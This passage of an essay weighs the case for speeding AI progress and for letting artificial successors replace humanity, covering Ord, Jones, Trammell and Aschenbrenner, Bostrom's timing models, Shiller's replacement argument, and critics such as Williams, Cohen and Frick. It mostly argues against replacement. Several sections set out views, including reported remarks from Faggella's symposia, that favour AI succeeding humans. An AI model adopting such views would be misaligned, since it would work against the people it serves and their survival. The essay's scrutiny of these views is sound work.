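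Ord does not claim that progress is bad, or that a moving end is the more likely kind. He compares progress only with the same progress a year earlier, so his argument does not weaken the case against stagnation. In the example, a society that stayed at a quality of 10 for a hundred years would score 1,000, far below the 5,989.5 that progress scores even with a moving end. Stagnation would match that score only if it let humanity survive for about six hundred years.

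The result also depends on the present being good overall. Some people think the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human life today. If they are right, skipping a year is a gain even if humanity also ends a year sooner.

### Speeding progress up and choosing its direction

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord distinguishes advancing progress from speeding it up. Advancing progress by one year keeps humanity exactly one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been, while speeding it up creates a lead that keeps growing. With a 1% speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101.

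In the same example, a 1% speed-up makes quality 10 + 1.01t. If the date of humanity's end stays fixed, the total rises to 6,050. If the end comes 1% sooner, the total falls to about 5,941. The break-even probability is about 46%, roughly half what it was for a one-year advance. Most of a speed-up's benefit comes late, and if the end moves, the speed-up shortens every stage of history, including the best ones.

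Defenders of the argument from speed expect machines to keep progress moving faster than people could. That would be a speed-up, so the argument has to meet the stricter of the two tests. Ord adds that many apparent speed-ups are only advances. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought forward something that would have happened anyway.

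Even when the date of humanity's end is fixed, the value of an advance depends on how much better the final years are than the present, not on how many years there are. Suppose quality rises from 10 to 110 and then stays there for a million years. Advancing progress by a year still gains only 100 points, while raising humanity's chance of surviving the next century by one percentage point gains more than a million. Ord therefore thinks that efforts to advance progress can rival efforts to reduce extinction risk only if they also do something else, such as making the future safer.

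One way to do that is to favour some kinds of progress over others. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "differential technological development". A government might fund vaccines and disease detection while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer a deadly virus. Ord points out that if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. He suggests that it might be good to speed up moral and institutional progress, and that it might even be good to delay technological and economic progress.

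This matters for the argument from speed because AI speeds up some activities much more than others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, the number of code changes grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them. Anyone who says that faster progress is better should explain which parts of society will get faster, and whether they include the parts that catch mistakes.

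### Trading delay against risk

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) begins with an apparently overwhelming case for haste. If people could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay loses about a hundred trillion potential human lives, by a conservative estimate.

Yet Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the well-being that is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom estimates that cutting it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

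This argument justifies a delay only if the delay makes people safer. If nobody works on safety during a ten-year delay, progress comes ten years later with no gain in safety. The argument also assumes that future people count as much as living ones and that there will be an enormous number of them.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a society deciding how long to run an AI that boosts economic growth but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a yearly probability δ of extinction. In the simplest version, the society can switch the AI off at any time, after which consumption stays constant and the risk of extinction ends.

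One more year of AI raises all later consumption by g but carries a chance δ of losing all later life. So the society should keep going as long as

V < g / δ

where V is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In Jones's example, growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, so g / δ is 10. V starts at 6, meaning that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, V rises, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar.

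How fast V rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. V then rises by 1 whenever consumption grows by a factor of *e*, and it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance that the AI has killed everyone is about one in three. If the benefit shrinks faster (a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), V reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. The society then stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

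Both societies face the same growth and danger from AI, but one runs it for forty years and the other for less than five, only because they value extra wealth differently. If the yearly risk were 2%, g / δ would be 5, which is below 6, so neither society would switch it on.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Jones's society is perfectly safe once it switches off the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reply that the world would still be dangerous if all development stopped today. Countries would still have nuclear weapons, and laboratories could still engineer viruses. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924, which may have been a safer year than this one. People would then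 have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough resets, one of those standoffs would eventually end in disaster.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Faster growth gets people through the dangerous levels in less time, though it doesn't let them skip any. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 0.5% a year for the next 100 years at the present pace of progress, after which technology makes the world safe. The chance of survival is 61%. If progress goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78%. If technology never makes the world safe, a catastrophe is certain in the long run at any pace, although faster growth may bring it sooner.

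This can reverse Ord's result for a moving end. In the 10 + t example, skipping a year loses 10.5 points. But if people also skip a risk of catastrophe in that year, their expected gain is that risk multiplied by the 5,989.5 points that come after the year. The gain exceeds the loss if the risk is above about 0.18%. Ord accepts that an advance could be worthwhile in this way.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies can afford more safety. They expect risk to rise and then fall as technology advances, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after an economist who thought inequality followed that pattern. In their model, a society with technology level A consumes a share x of what it could and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

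Aᵅ × xᵝ

with β greater than α. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they give up half, they consume as much as before and face only half the original risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of the idea in similar terms. Growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but people spend fewer years in danger before they are rich enough to make safety a priority.

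Some danger, however, comes from trying a new technology rather than from existing ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If an experiment has a 1% chance of destroying the world, it has that chance whether scientists run it this year or next, so hurrying doesn't change the total risk. But hurrying increases the risk if running many experiments at once leaves people less time to learn from each one.

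The table shows how the two kinds of risk combine if the dangerous stage lasts 100 years at the present pace and doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk from new experiments.

| Pace of progress | Length of the stage | Yearly risk from existing technology | Yearly risk from new experiments | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 years | 0.4% | 0.025% | 43% |
| Present | 100 years | 0.4% | 0.1% | 61% |
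| Double | 50 years | 0.4% | 0.4% | 67% |
| Four times | 25 years | 0.4% | 1.6% | 61% |
| Eight times | 12.5 years | 0.4% | 6.4% | 43% |

On these invented figures, going twice as fast is safest, and going eight times as fast is as dangerous as slowing to half speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally, in a passage quoted in the business essay *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate of growth may have an upper limit but is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that this rate is usually positive and "may easily be high". Someone who wants faster AI progress would still have to show that its current pace is below the safest one.

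The theory also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together, or that a sensible planner responds to the new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that much can go wrong otherwise. In one of their examples, protective tools and policies improve independently, reducing the yearly risk by a factor of (1 + t)², while dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever if k is below 1, but none if faster development pushes k above 1.

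Critics doubt that the sensible planner exists. According to a discussion of the 2020 version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that the paper treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. In reality, rival governments and companies make these decisions, and each may fear that caution will make it fall behind. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), agree that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. They add that an AI's values might become fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, in which case the safety spending might never happen.

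*Summary: High risk, low reward* describes another objection to the 2020 version, from the philosopher David Thorstad. That version made risk depend on consumption, but the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology, so consuming less might not help much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model escapes this criticism because technology now raises the risk directly. The newer model still assumes that people can buy safety by giving up some consumption. That seems reasonable for pandemics, where the money can pay for detection and vaccines, but it is less clear for an AI that nobody knows how to make safe.

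### The people who cannot wait

Delaying a technology also harms the people it would have helped. Jones finds that people would accept much more risk from AI if it also reduced deaths from disease, because they would be risking their lives to live longer and not just to get richer. Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the deaths that faster progress might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that served human interests could prevent most such deaths. Critics compare building one to playing Russian roulette, but he compares it to having risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because a patient who refuses the operation isn't safe either.

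Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everybody dies at once. Launching it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

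(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. This alarming figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

Another option is to delay the technology for a time. Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes sense as long as a year of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying in that year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, at which point the risk is about 19%. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months. The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify one.

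In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In that case, Bostrom often recommends pausing for months or a few years at that stage, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban.

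People may reasonably be more cautious than they are in the basic model. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, even though their average life expectancy would be unchanged. Bostrom allows for moderate caution of this kind and gets somewhat longer delays. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, fewer people would die during the wait. In his online note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves out other important considerations.

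Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's formula can represent this fear as a high value of x, but nobody can reliably measure x, and a modest change in x can change the recommended delay from months to years.

Bostrom's case is the best reason in this debate for wanting AI soon, but it doesn't support succession, because all the benefits he counts go to people alive today. A superintelligence that replaced them would give them none of those 1,400 years.

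### Discounting and whose lives count

Economists usually discount later benefits, meaning they give them less weight. Ord separates several reasons for this. A dollar will mean less to our descendants if they are richer, but that is a reason to discount money, not well-being. Our descendants may also never exist, but a model can include that possibility directly through the end date or the yearly risk. The remaining reason is pure time preference, caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Ord rejects it for choices about other people's lives, and cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when others receive a benefit.

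Even a small amount of pure time preference changes Ord's result. In the 10 + t example with a moving end, advancing progress by a year lowers the undiscounted total from 6,000 to 5,989.5. With a discount rate of 1% a year, it raises the total from about 3,275 to 3,297, because the good years come sooner and the year lost at the end of history is so far off that it hardly counts. The effect turns positive at a rate of only about 0.2%. Ord replies that progress would then be a way of "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

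In Bostrom's basic model, discounting has the opposite effect. A 3% discount rate cuts the highest acceptable risk of an immediate launch from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, while the danger is immediate. But discounting can favour an earlier launch again if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

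Whose lives count makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if its builders launch it now, and a 10% chance if they wait ten years. The table uses Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for a successful launch and, except for the 20-year-old, his assumption of a constant death rate. The last row assumes humanity will last a million years if it survives the launch.

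| Whose future | Expected years if launched now | Expected years after a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| A sick person with 5 years left on average | 1,120 | 175 |
| A person with 40 years left on average | 1,120 | 990 |
| A healthy 20-year-old with a 1% chance of dying within ten years | 1,120 | 1,257 |
| Humanity as a whole | 800,000 | 900,000 |

The sick person has an excellent reason to hurry, and the 20-year-old has a fairly good reason to wait. For humanity as a whole, ten years is a trivial price for halving the risk, as "Astronomical Waste" would suggest. (The last row also leaves open whether artificial successors would count as part of humanity's future.)

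Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off usually moves the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He grants that a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but adds that they may want an earlier launch for her sake.

We can't determine from expected years whether the sick person may impose the gamble on the 20-year-old, who would lose by it and may never have agreed to it. Ord acknowledges a similar limit to his own framework, which measures how much value is at stake but doesn't cover personal freedoms or rules that people should never break.

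## Judging the case for replacing people with better successors

The fourth step of the argument from speed combines two claims, that people should be replaced and that we should hurry. Someone who sees no need to hurry might still think that people should eventually make way for better successors. In the strongest defence of that view, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller hardly mentions speed. He argues from the quality of the lives that artificial beings could lead. He thinks that once people can build such beings, the decent thing would be to let humanity die out and leave them the planet.

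### The argument from better lives

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally. These minds could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He points out only that engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, and that a creature with artificial neurons could behave much as we do. He doesn't try to prove that these minds would be conscious.

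He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, we grow old and ill, want things we can't have, and treat each other cruelly. Artificial beings could instead be wise, kind, good-humoured and permanently healthy. Leaving out our failings may be harder than he supposes, since engineers train today's AI on human writing, which contains plenty of malice and prejudice.

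The moral part of the argument starts from a duty that most people accept, which is not to benefit ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us, even if our choice also changes who will be born. He calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. For example, a country does wrong if it floods its descendants' coasts to save a little on fuel. From this he derives the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if different individuals will exist as a result.

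Anyone who accepts a duty not to harm but rejects a duty to benefit has to identify a morally important difference between them. One possible difference is that making things worse is more serious than failing to make them better, but Shiller doubts that this matters much. Another is that we mustn't lower anyone's well-being but needn't raise it. Shiller replies that our choices usually determine *who* will live in the far future, so we can't raise or lower the well-being of particular future people. We can only bring about a better-off population or a worse-off one, and if we must not choose the worse-off one, we have to choose the better-off one.

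He also argues that nearly every large policy will both help and harm future people, so governments could hardly ever act if only the harm counted.

One could answer that the future has a default course, which we must not worsen but need not improve. Shiller thinks it is hard to identify a default when everything depends on what we choose. In this case it seems fairly easy, because people will go on having children unless they make a great collective effort to stop.

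The last premise is that land, energy, materials and effort are limited, and whatever sustains a human life could sustain a better artificial one. Shiller borrows from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argued in 2001 that parents who can choose among possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller says, it doesn't matter that the child is made of silicon. The benefit would also recur in every later generation, while the loss to people would occur only once.

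### How an extinction without force would go

Shiller sets strict limits on replacement. He rejects forcing it on living people and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. People who want biological children may have them. He does not claim that replacement is a duty. He imagines that one generation might have only artificial children, or that each human generation might be much smaller than the last.

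The second route would be slow. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would take 33 generations, or about 800 years, to disappear, and that assumes nobody drops out of the plan. If 1% of people, or 80 million, refused and had three children per couple, and their descendants did the same, their numbers would grow by half each generation and reach 8 billion in less than 300 years. Children don't always share their parents' wishes, but the example shows that voluntary extinction needs almost everyone to agree in every generation. Otherwise, successors who respected these limits would have to live alongside people.

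The principle also requires that we lose comparatively little, which is disputable. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, but no more people will be born. Scheffler thinks many of us would lose enthusiasm for much of what we do, because teaching, medical research and even ordinary pleasures depend more than we realize on the belief that others will come after us.

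Shiller anticipates the worry that the last people would despair, and replies that they need not, since they would have their artificial offspring for company. That would help a novelist, who could still hope for readers, more than a cancer researcher, whose future patients will never be born.

### Three objections and his replies

A reader might object that human imperfection makes our lives better, because an achievement means more if we could have failed. Shiller accepts this but answers that designers could give artificial beings imperfections too, making them die, gamble, or mostly fail to find romance. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and nobody teaches their children to mismanage money so that paying off the debts will mean more later. This reply is convincing but incomplete, because designers would need to know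 which hardships improve a life, and people have never agreed about that.

Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. He answers that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that many of our failings come from complex interactions between genes and upbringing. He also says that "we are making much more rapid progress toward artificial intelligence" than towards curing our bad traits.

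Speed enters his argument only here, as a forecast of which project will finish first. He doesn't estimate how far either project still has to go, and he compares the wrong things. Researchers can show that machines are getting better at mathematics, but his argument depends on progress toward machines whose *lives go well*, which nobody has measured.

If human enhancement did catch up, he would still say that people take too many resources to maintain. This is a factual claim that might be false. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip uses several hundred. But people also need food, heating and transport, and the world uses roughly 2,500 watts per person. Artificial beings could need much less energy than people or much more, depending on how many chips a good life requires.

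The remaining objection is that humanity, like gorillas and blue whales, adds to the world's variety. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people are, and he doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He adds that people have destroyed much natural diversity, and that an artificial population might give much of the Earth back to nature. That last reply is hard to reconcile with a footnote in which he finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all wild animals with artificial creatures, to end their suffering.

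He then concedes that keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal. His main disagreement with someone who favours coexistence is therefore about how many people should remain.

### People who will never exist

Both of Shiller's principles include the clause "even if doing so will affect the identity" of future people. He needs it because of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country chooses to burn coal for another fifty years. The choice changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive their children. After two centuries, nobody alive in that country would have existed under a cleaner policy. Their climate is terrible, but if their lives are still worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they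 would never have been born.

Parfit concluded that the choice is still wrong, so a choice can be wrong without being worse for anyone. This helps the case for replacement, because if a future can be worse without harming anyone, it can also be better without benefiting anyone. It is then no objection that replacement wouldn't make the artificial beings better off, since they wouldn't otherwise exist.

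The same problem also supplies a reply. If we never build the artificial beings, we wrong no one, because beings who are never built don't exist to be wronged. Only people who exist could complain, including would-be grandparents. So philosophers who think a choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone will see no reason to replace humanity. But they must also say that the coal policy wrongs none of the people who live with its results, which is hard to accept. Shiller calls the view that we owe future generations little "an extreme view that has found few adherents".

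Critics of replacement don't need to go that far. In the coal example, people will live in that country whatever we do, and we are deciding how good to make conditions for them. With replacement, we would be deciding whether one kind of being should stop having descendants so that another can have more.

Suppose two families live on a small island with room for only six more children. One family's children have good lives, and the other's have only fairly good lives. Few of us think that the second family ought to have no children so that the first can have six. Savulescu's principle doesn't imply this either, because it ranks only the possible children of the same parents. Shiller applies the principle to replacement by describing artificial beings as our own children. If we think of them as somebody else's, the principle gives us no reason to make room for them.

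He can answer that the total well-being on the island would be higher with six happy children, and that this must count for something. It probably does, but he would then be relying on a general aim of producing as much well-being as possible, which is much more controversial than the duty not to ruin the climate.

### Adding successors without removing people

Even if we have a strong reason to create beings with wonderful lives, it doesn't follow that we should stop existing. That conclusion also requires the resources premise. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, is the best treatment of that premise.

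Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility that digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than people do. A digital mind might live on very little, feel pleasures far more intense than ours, or copy itself in minutes. They call a being that gets vastly more well-being than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much enjoyment from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it all of them.

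Speed can strengthen a claim that rests on a successor's experiences. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as ours could live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. But the argument from speed is about how fast a technology improves, not how fast it thinks. A fast-thinking mind would have the same claim even if it never improved, and rapid improvement would not give a claim to a machine that had no experiences.

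Fast copying also makes it hard to share things equally. Ten digital minds that doubled in number every week would outnumber a country of a million people after 17 weeks. If every mind received an equal income, the original inhabitants would by then get less than half of the total. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that society should plan in advance which kinds of digital minds to create, and that it would have to change some of its rules.

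Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: people take everything, the super-beneficiaries take everything, or people keep one part in 10,000 and the super-beneficiaries get the rest. A utilitarian should consider the third policy about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary people might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If wealth grew ten-thousandfold, one part in 10,000 would be as much as humanity owns today.

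That depends on growth, most of which would probably have to happen in space. One ten-thousandth of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, less than three-quarters of the area of Wales. If there were only the Earth to share, people would need a much larger part of it, and the conflict Shiller describes would be real.

Even so, his own principle doesn't support human extinction. The principle is that we should provide great benefits when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Suppose the same resources produce ten times as much well-being when artificial beings use them. If people keep 1% of the resources and artificial beings use the rest, total well-being is still 99.1% of the maximum. The last step, from a small humanity to none, adds less than 1% and takes everything people had left. Someone who accepts only this modest principle can stop before that step,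 though someone who wants the highest possible total will still take it, because even 1% of an enormous total is a lot of well-being.

### Successors that feel nothing

All of this assumes that the successors have experiences. If they are unconscious, like the machines George Eliot pictured, replacement won't produce better lives. Shiller says it is "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. He warns only that critics who rely on this doubt will have no answer if scientists resolve it.

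His footnote on consciousness compares machines to animals. We think dogs feel pain because they behave somewhat as we do and because similar processes cause the behaviour. Today's language models resemble us more in their behaviour than in the processes that cause it. They can write movingly about grief after training on billions of sentences by people who felt it, so their words are weak evidence that they feel anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. But nobody knows whether consciousness requires brain waves.

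The table shows how much this doubt matters, assuming a purely human future is worth 1 and a purely artificial one is worth 10 if the successors are conscious and 0 if they aren't.

| Who uses the resources | Value if successors are conscious | Value if they are not | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successors only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| People keep 1% for good | 9.91 | 0.01 | 4.96 |
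| People keep 1% and can reclaim the rest | 9.91 | 1 | 5.46 |

On these figures, replacing people is better than a purely human future if the successors have more than a 10% chance of being conscious. But keeping 1% for people, as in the last row, is better than replacement unless that chance is above about 92%, because the surviving people can discover a mistake and undo it. This assumes that they discover it early and still have the power to act. If they lack that power, keeping 1% protects them but does almost nothing to rescue the rest of the future.

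### Siding with humanity

Many people would refuse replacement even if they were sure the successors would be conscious and happy. Defenders of succession often call this refusal speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, as racists give some people's interests less weight because of their race. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in *Animal Liberation* (1975).

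Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of speciesism, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Richard Sutton makes a related point in a *Wall Street Journal* piece excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, saying that he sees nothing "sacred about human DNA".

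Someone can reject speciesism completely and still side with Musk. Giving equal weight to equal interests would forbid us to torture a conscious machine or ignore its suffering, but it doesn't require us to create such machines, let alone die out for them. A being that exists only as a plan has no interests, so we neglect none by not creating it. Similarly, people who reject racism don't conclude that one nation should stop having children so that a happier nation can use its land.

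Bernard Williams gave a bolder answer in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006. He agrees that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. People who care especially about human beings therefore care about what matters from a human point of view, which is the one they have, and are not making a mistake about our cosmic rank. Vox similarly argues that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us".

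Williams also denies that this loyalty is like racism. Racists usually feel they have to defend their preference with claims about intelligence or character, and those claims are false. A passer-by who pulls a stranger from a river because "it's a human being" isn't relying on any such claim. If benevolent, fair-minded aliens studied us carefully and concluded that the world would be better without us, Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

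Singer replied that people have heard this question before, in wars and ethnic conflicts, where leaders ask it to make their followers stop thinking about whether their side is right. Williams's answer doesn't remove this serious objection, because if loyalty to a group needs no further reason, a nationalist can claim the same excuse.

Williams's argument is stronger when the group is defending its existence. We condemn nationalists mainly for what they do to other people, and very few of us think a nation must prove its superiority before it may survive. His argument therefore supports a right to refuse extinction, but gives much less support to mistreating conscious machines. Such machines could also ask each other which side they were on, so the argument cannot settle a conflict between humans and machines once both exist.

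In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), G. A. Cohen argues that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to preserve it even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. People who see only amounts of value will trade one valuable thing for another whenever the total goes up, and Cohen thinks they fail to value the thing itself. For example, a curator who would happily burn a fine old painting to make room for a slightly finer new one doesn't care about paintings. Cohen's reason for preserving what we have doesn't depend on loyalty to a species.

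Shiller's proposal would end no existing person's life early, but it would end other things that exist now, such as families, languages, religions and the human species, and Cohen's argument applies to them. A big enough improvement can outweigh Cohen's bias towards existing things. He also says the bias protects only what is good, so it gives no reason to conserve cancer or cruelty.

A defender of succession could object that our descendants in ten thousand years may be as strange to us as any machine, so humanity as we know it will disappear anyway. That may be true, but how it disappears matters. Latin gradually turned into Italian, and in every century parents could talk to their children. If an empire had forced everyone to switch from Latin to a better-designed language, something that gradual change preserved would have been lost. Cohen's view therefore allows people to change a great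 deal, but it counts against replacing them with beings designed from scratch, unless artificial children grow up in human families and take over gradually.

In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick argues that it matters that there are people in the future because humanity is valuable for its own sake, given capacities such as complex language, moral reasoning, art and science. In his view, we should want humanity to survive for roughly the reason we want a remarkable species or culture to survive. He doesn't appeal to the benefit to future people, since he denies that we have a reason to create someone just because that person would be happy.

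Frick's view blocks the argument that more happiness always gives us a reason to create more beings. It is less decisive against replacement in general, because artificial minds with all the traits Shiller assumes would have every capacity on Frick's list. A defender of Frick has to add, as Cohen would, that humanity matters as the particular bearer of those capacities. And if the aim is for the species to survive, a few million people might be enough, so the token communities discussed earlier might satisfy it.

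Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, treat a successor as a last resort. They hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should protect them from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to kill everyone, they think it might be useful to plan a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on. A person without children can plan to leave a house to a friend without having any reason to die sooner. Similarly, someone can support a successor as insurance against extinction and still oppose replacing people.

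### Faggella's "worthy successor"

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him as defining it as superior to all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three qualities, which repeats the step from "advanced" to "better". Survival alone is a poor test of moral value, since horseshoe crabs have existed far longer than humans.

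At a symposium he held in a $30 million mansion, Faggella also described the aim as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life, according to a 2025 *WIRED* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. If "you" means everyone, this definition would be a very demanding safeguard, because no successor would be worthy until nearly all of humanity welcomed it, but it would hardly be a safeguard if "you" means only the symposium's guests.

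In September 2025 Faggella held another symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave and said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

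In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences we can't imagine. The comparison better supports adding successors than replacing people, since one torch can light another without being put out.

Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed with each other. Some were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to improve their own bodies and minds. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. By the same reasoning, it would be nearly as acceptable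 for humans to die out and leave behind only a library of their writing.

These conversations show that some people close to the technology hold such views, but not how many. The guests came by invitation, Vox could name only the keynote speakers, and the article is openly hostile to successionism. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted by Futurism, thinks there are few believers but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

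None of the qualities in Faggella's definition concerns the speed of improvement. He has also said that a successor must be conscious and capable of "autopoiesis", meaning that it can keep evolving and producing new experiences. Autopoiesis comes closest to a requirement about speed, but a successor could satisfy it by developing at any pace. A being that took ten thousand years to build and changed slowly afterwards could meet all his criteria.

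Other people set similar conditions. The cosmologist Martin Rees's episode of Faggella's interview series is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" (The Trajectory, *Martin Rees*). Astral Codex Ten describes AIs as more acceptable successors if they are clearly distinct individuals, and also considers whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Any powerful AI will probably study physics, which is useful for almost every goal, but it might have no use for music. We can't tell from a successor's rate of improvement whether it has any of these qualities.

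### Whether self-improvement favours people

Some opponents of succession accept that improvement is what matters and argue that this favours humanity. Living things have been changing and adapting for almost four billion years, from single cells to beings that do science. People still design most of the improvements in AI, so AI has hardly any record of improving by itself. These opponents conclude that if we want improvement to continue for a very long time, we should trust the line of descent that has already improved for so long. If machines replaced people and later stopped improving, progress could end altogether.

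Replacing people with more intelligent successors could permanently eliminate useful human traits that nobody has noticed. Suppose someone replaced every ant with a new kind that was as intelligent as a pigeon but had no instinct to dig nests, leave scent trails or look after its young. The new ants would soon die out because their intelligence wouldn't make up for the missing instincts, and there would be no old ants left to bring back. In humans, one such trait may be that each generation differs from its parents enough to adapt but not so much that it loses everything they learned. An AI that rewrote itself might stop improving if it was too cautious, or stop working if it changed too freely.

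The argument rightly uses duration as evidence, which is better than a high rate over a few years. But it relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The rule works only when we know little else. For a day-old baby, it gives roughly even odds of surviving another day, which is absurd given how much we know about babies. The comparison is also uneven because it includes the whole history of life in the human record, even the long ages before there were people, but starts AI's record at its first independent step. If culture is part of our record, some of it can count toward AI's record too, since people trained AI on that culture.

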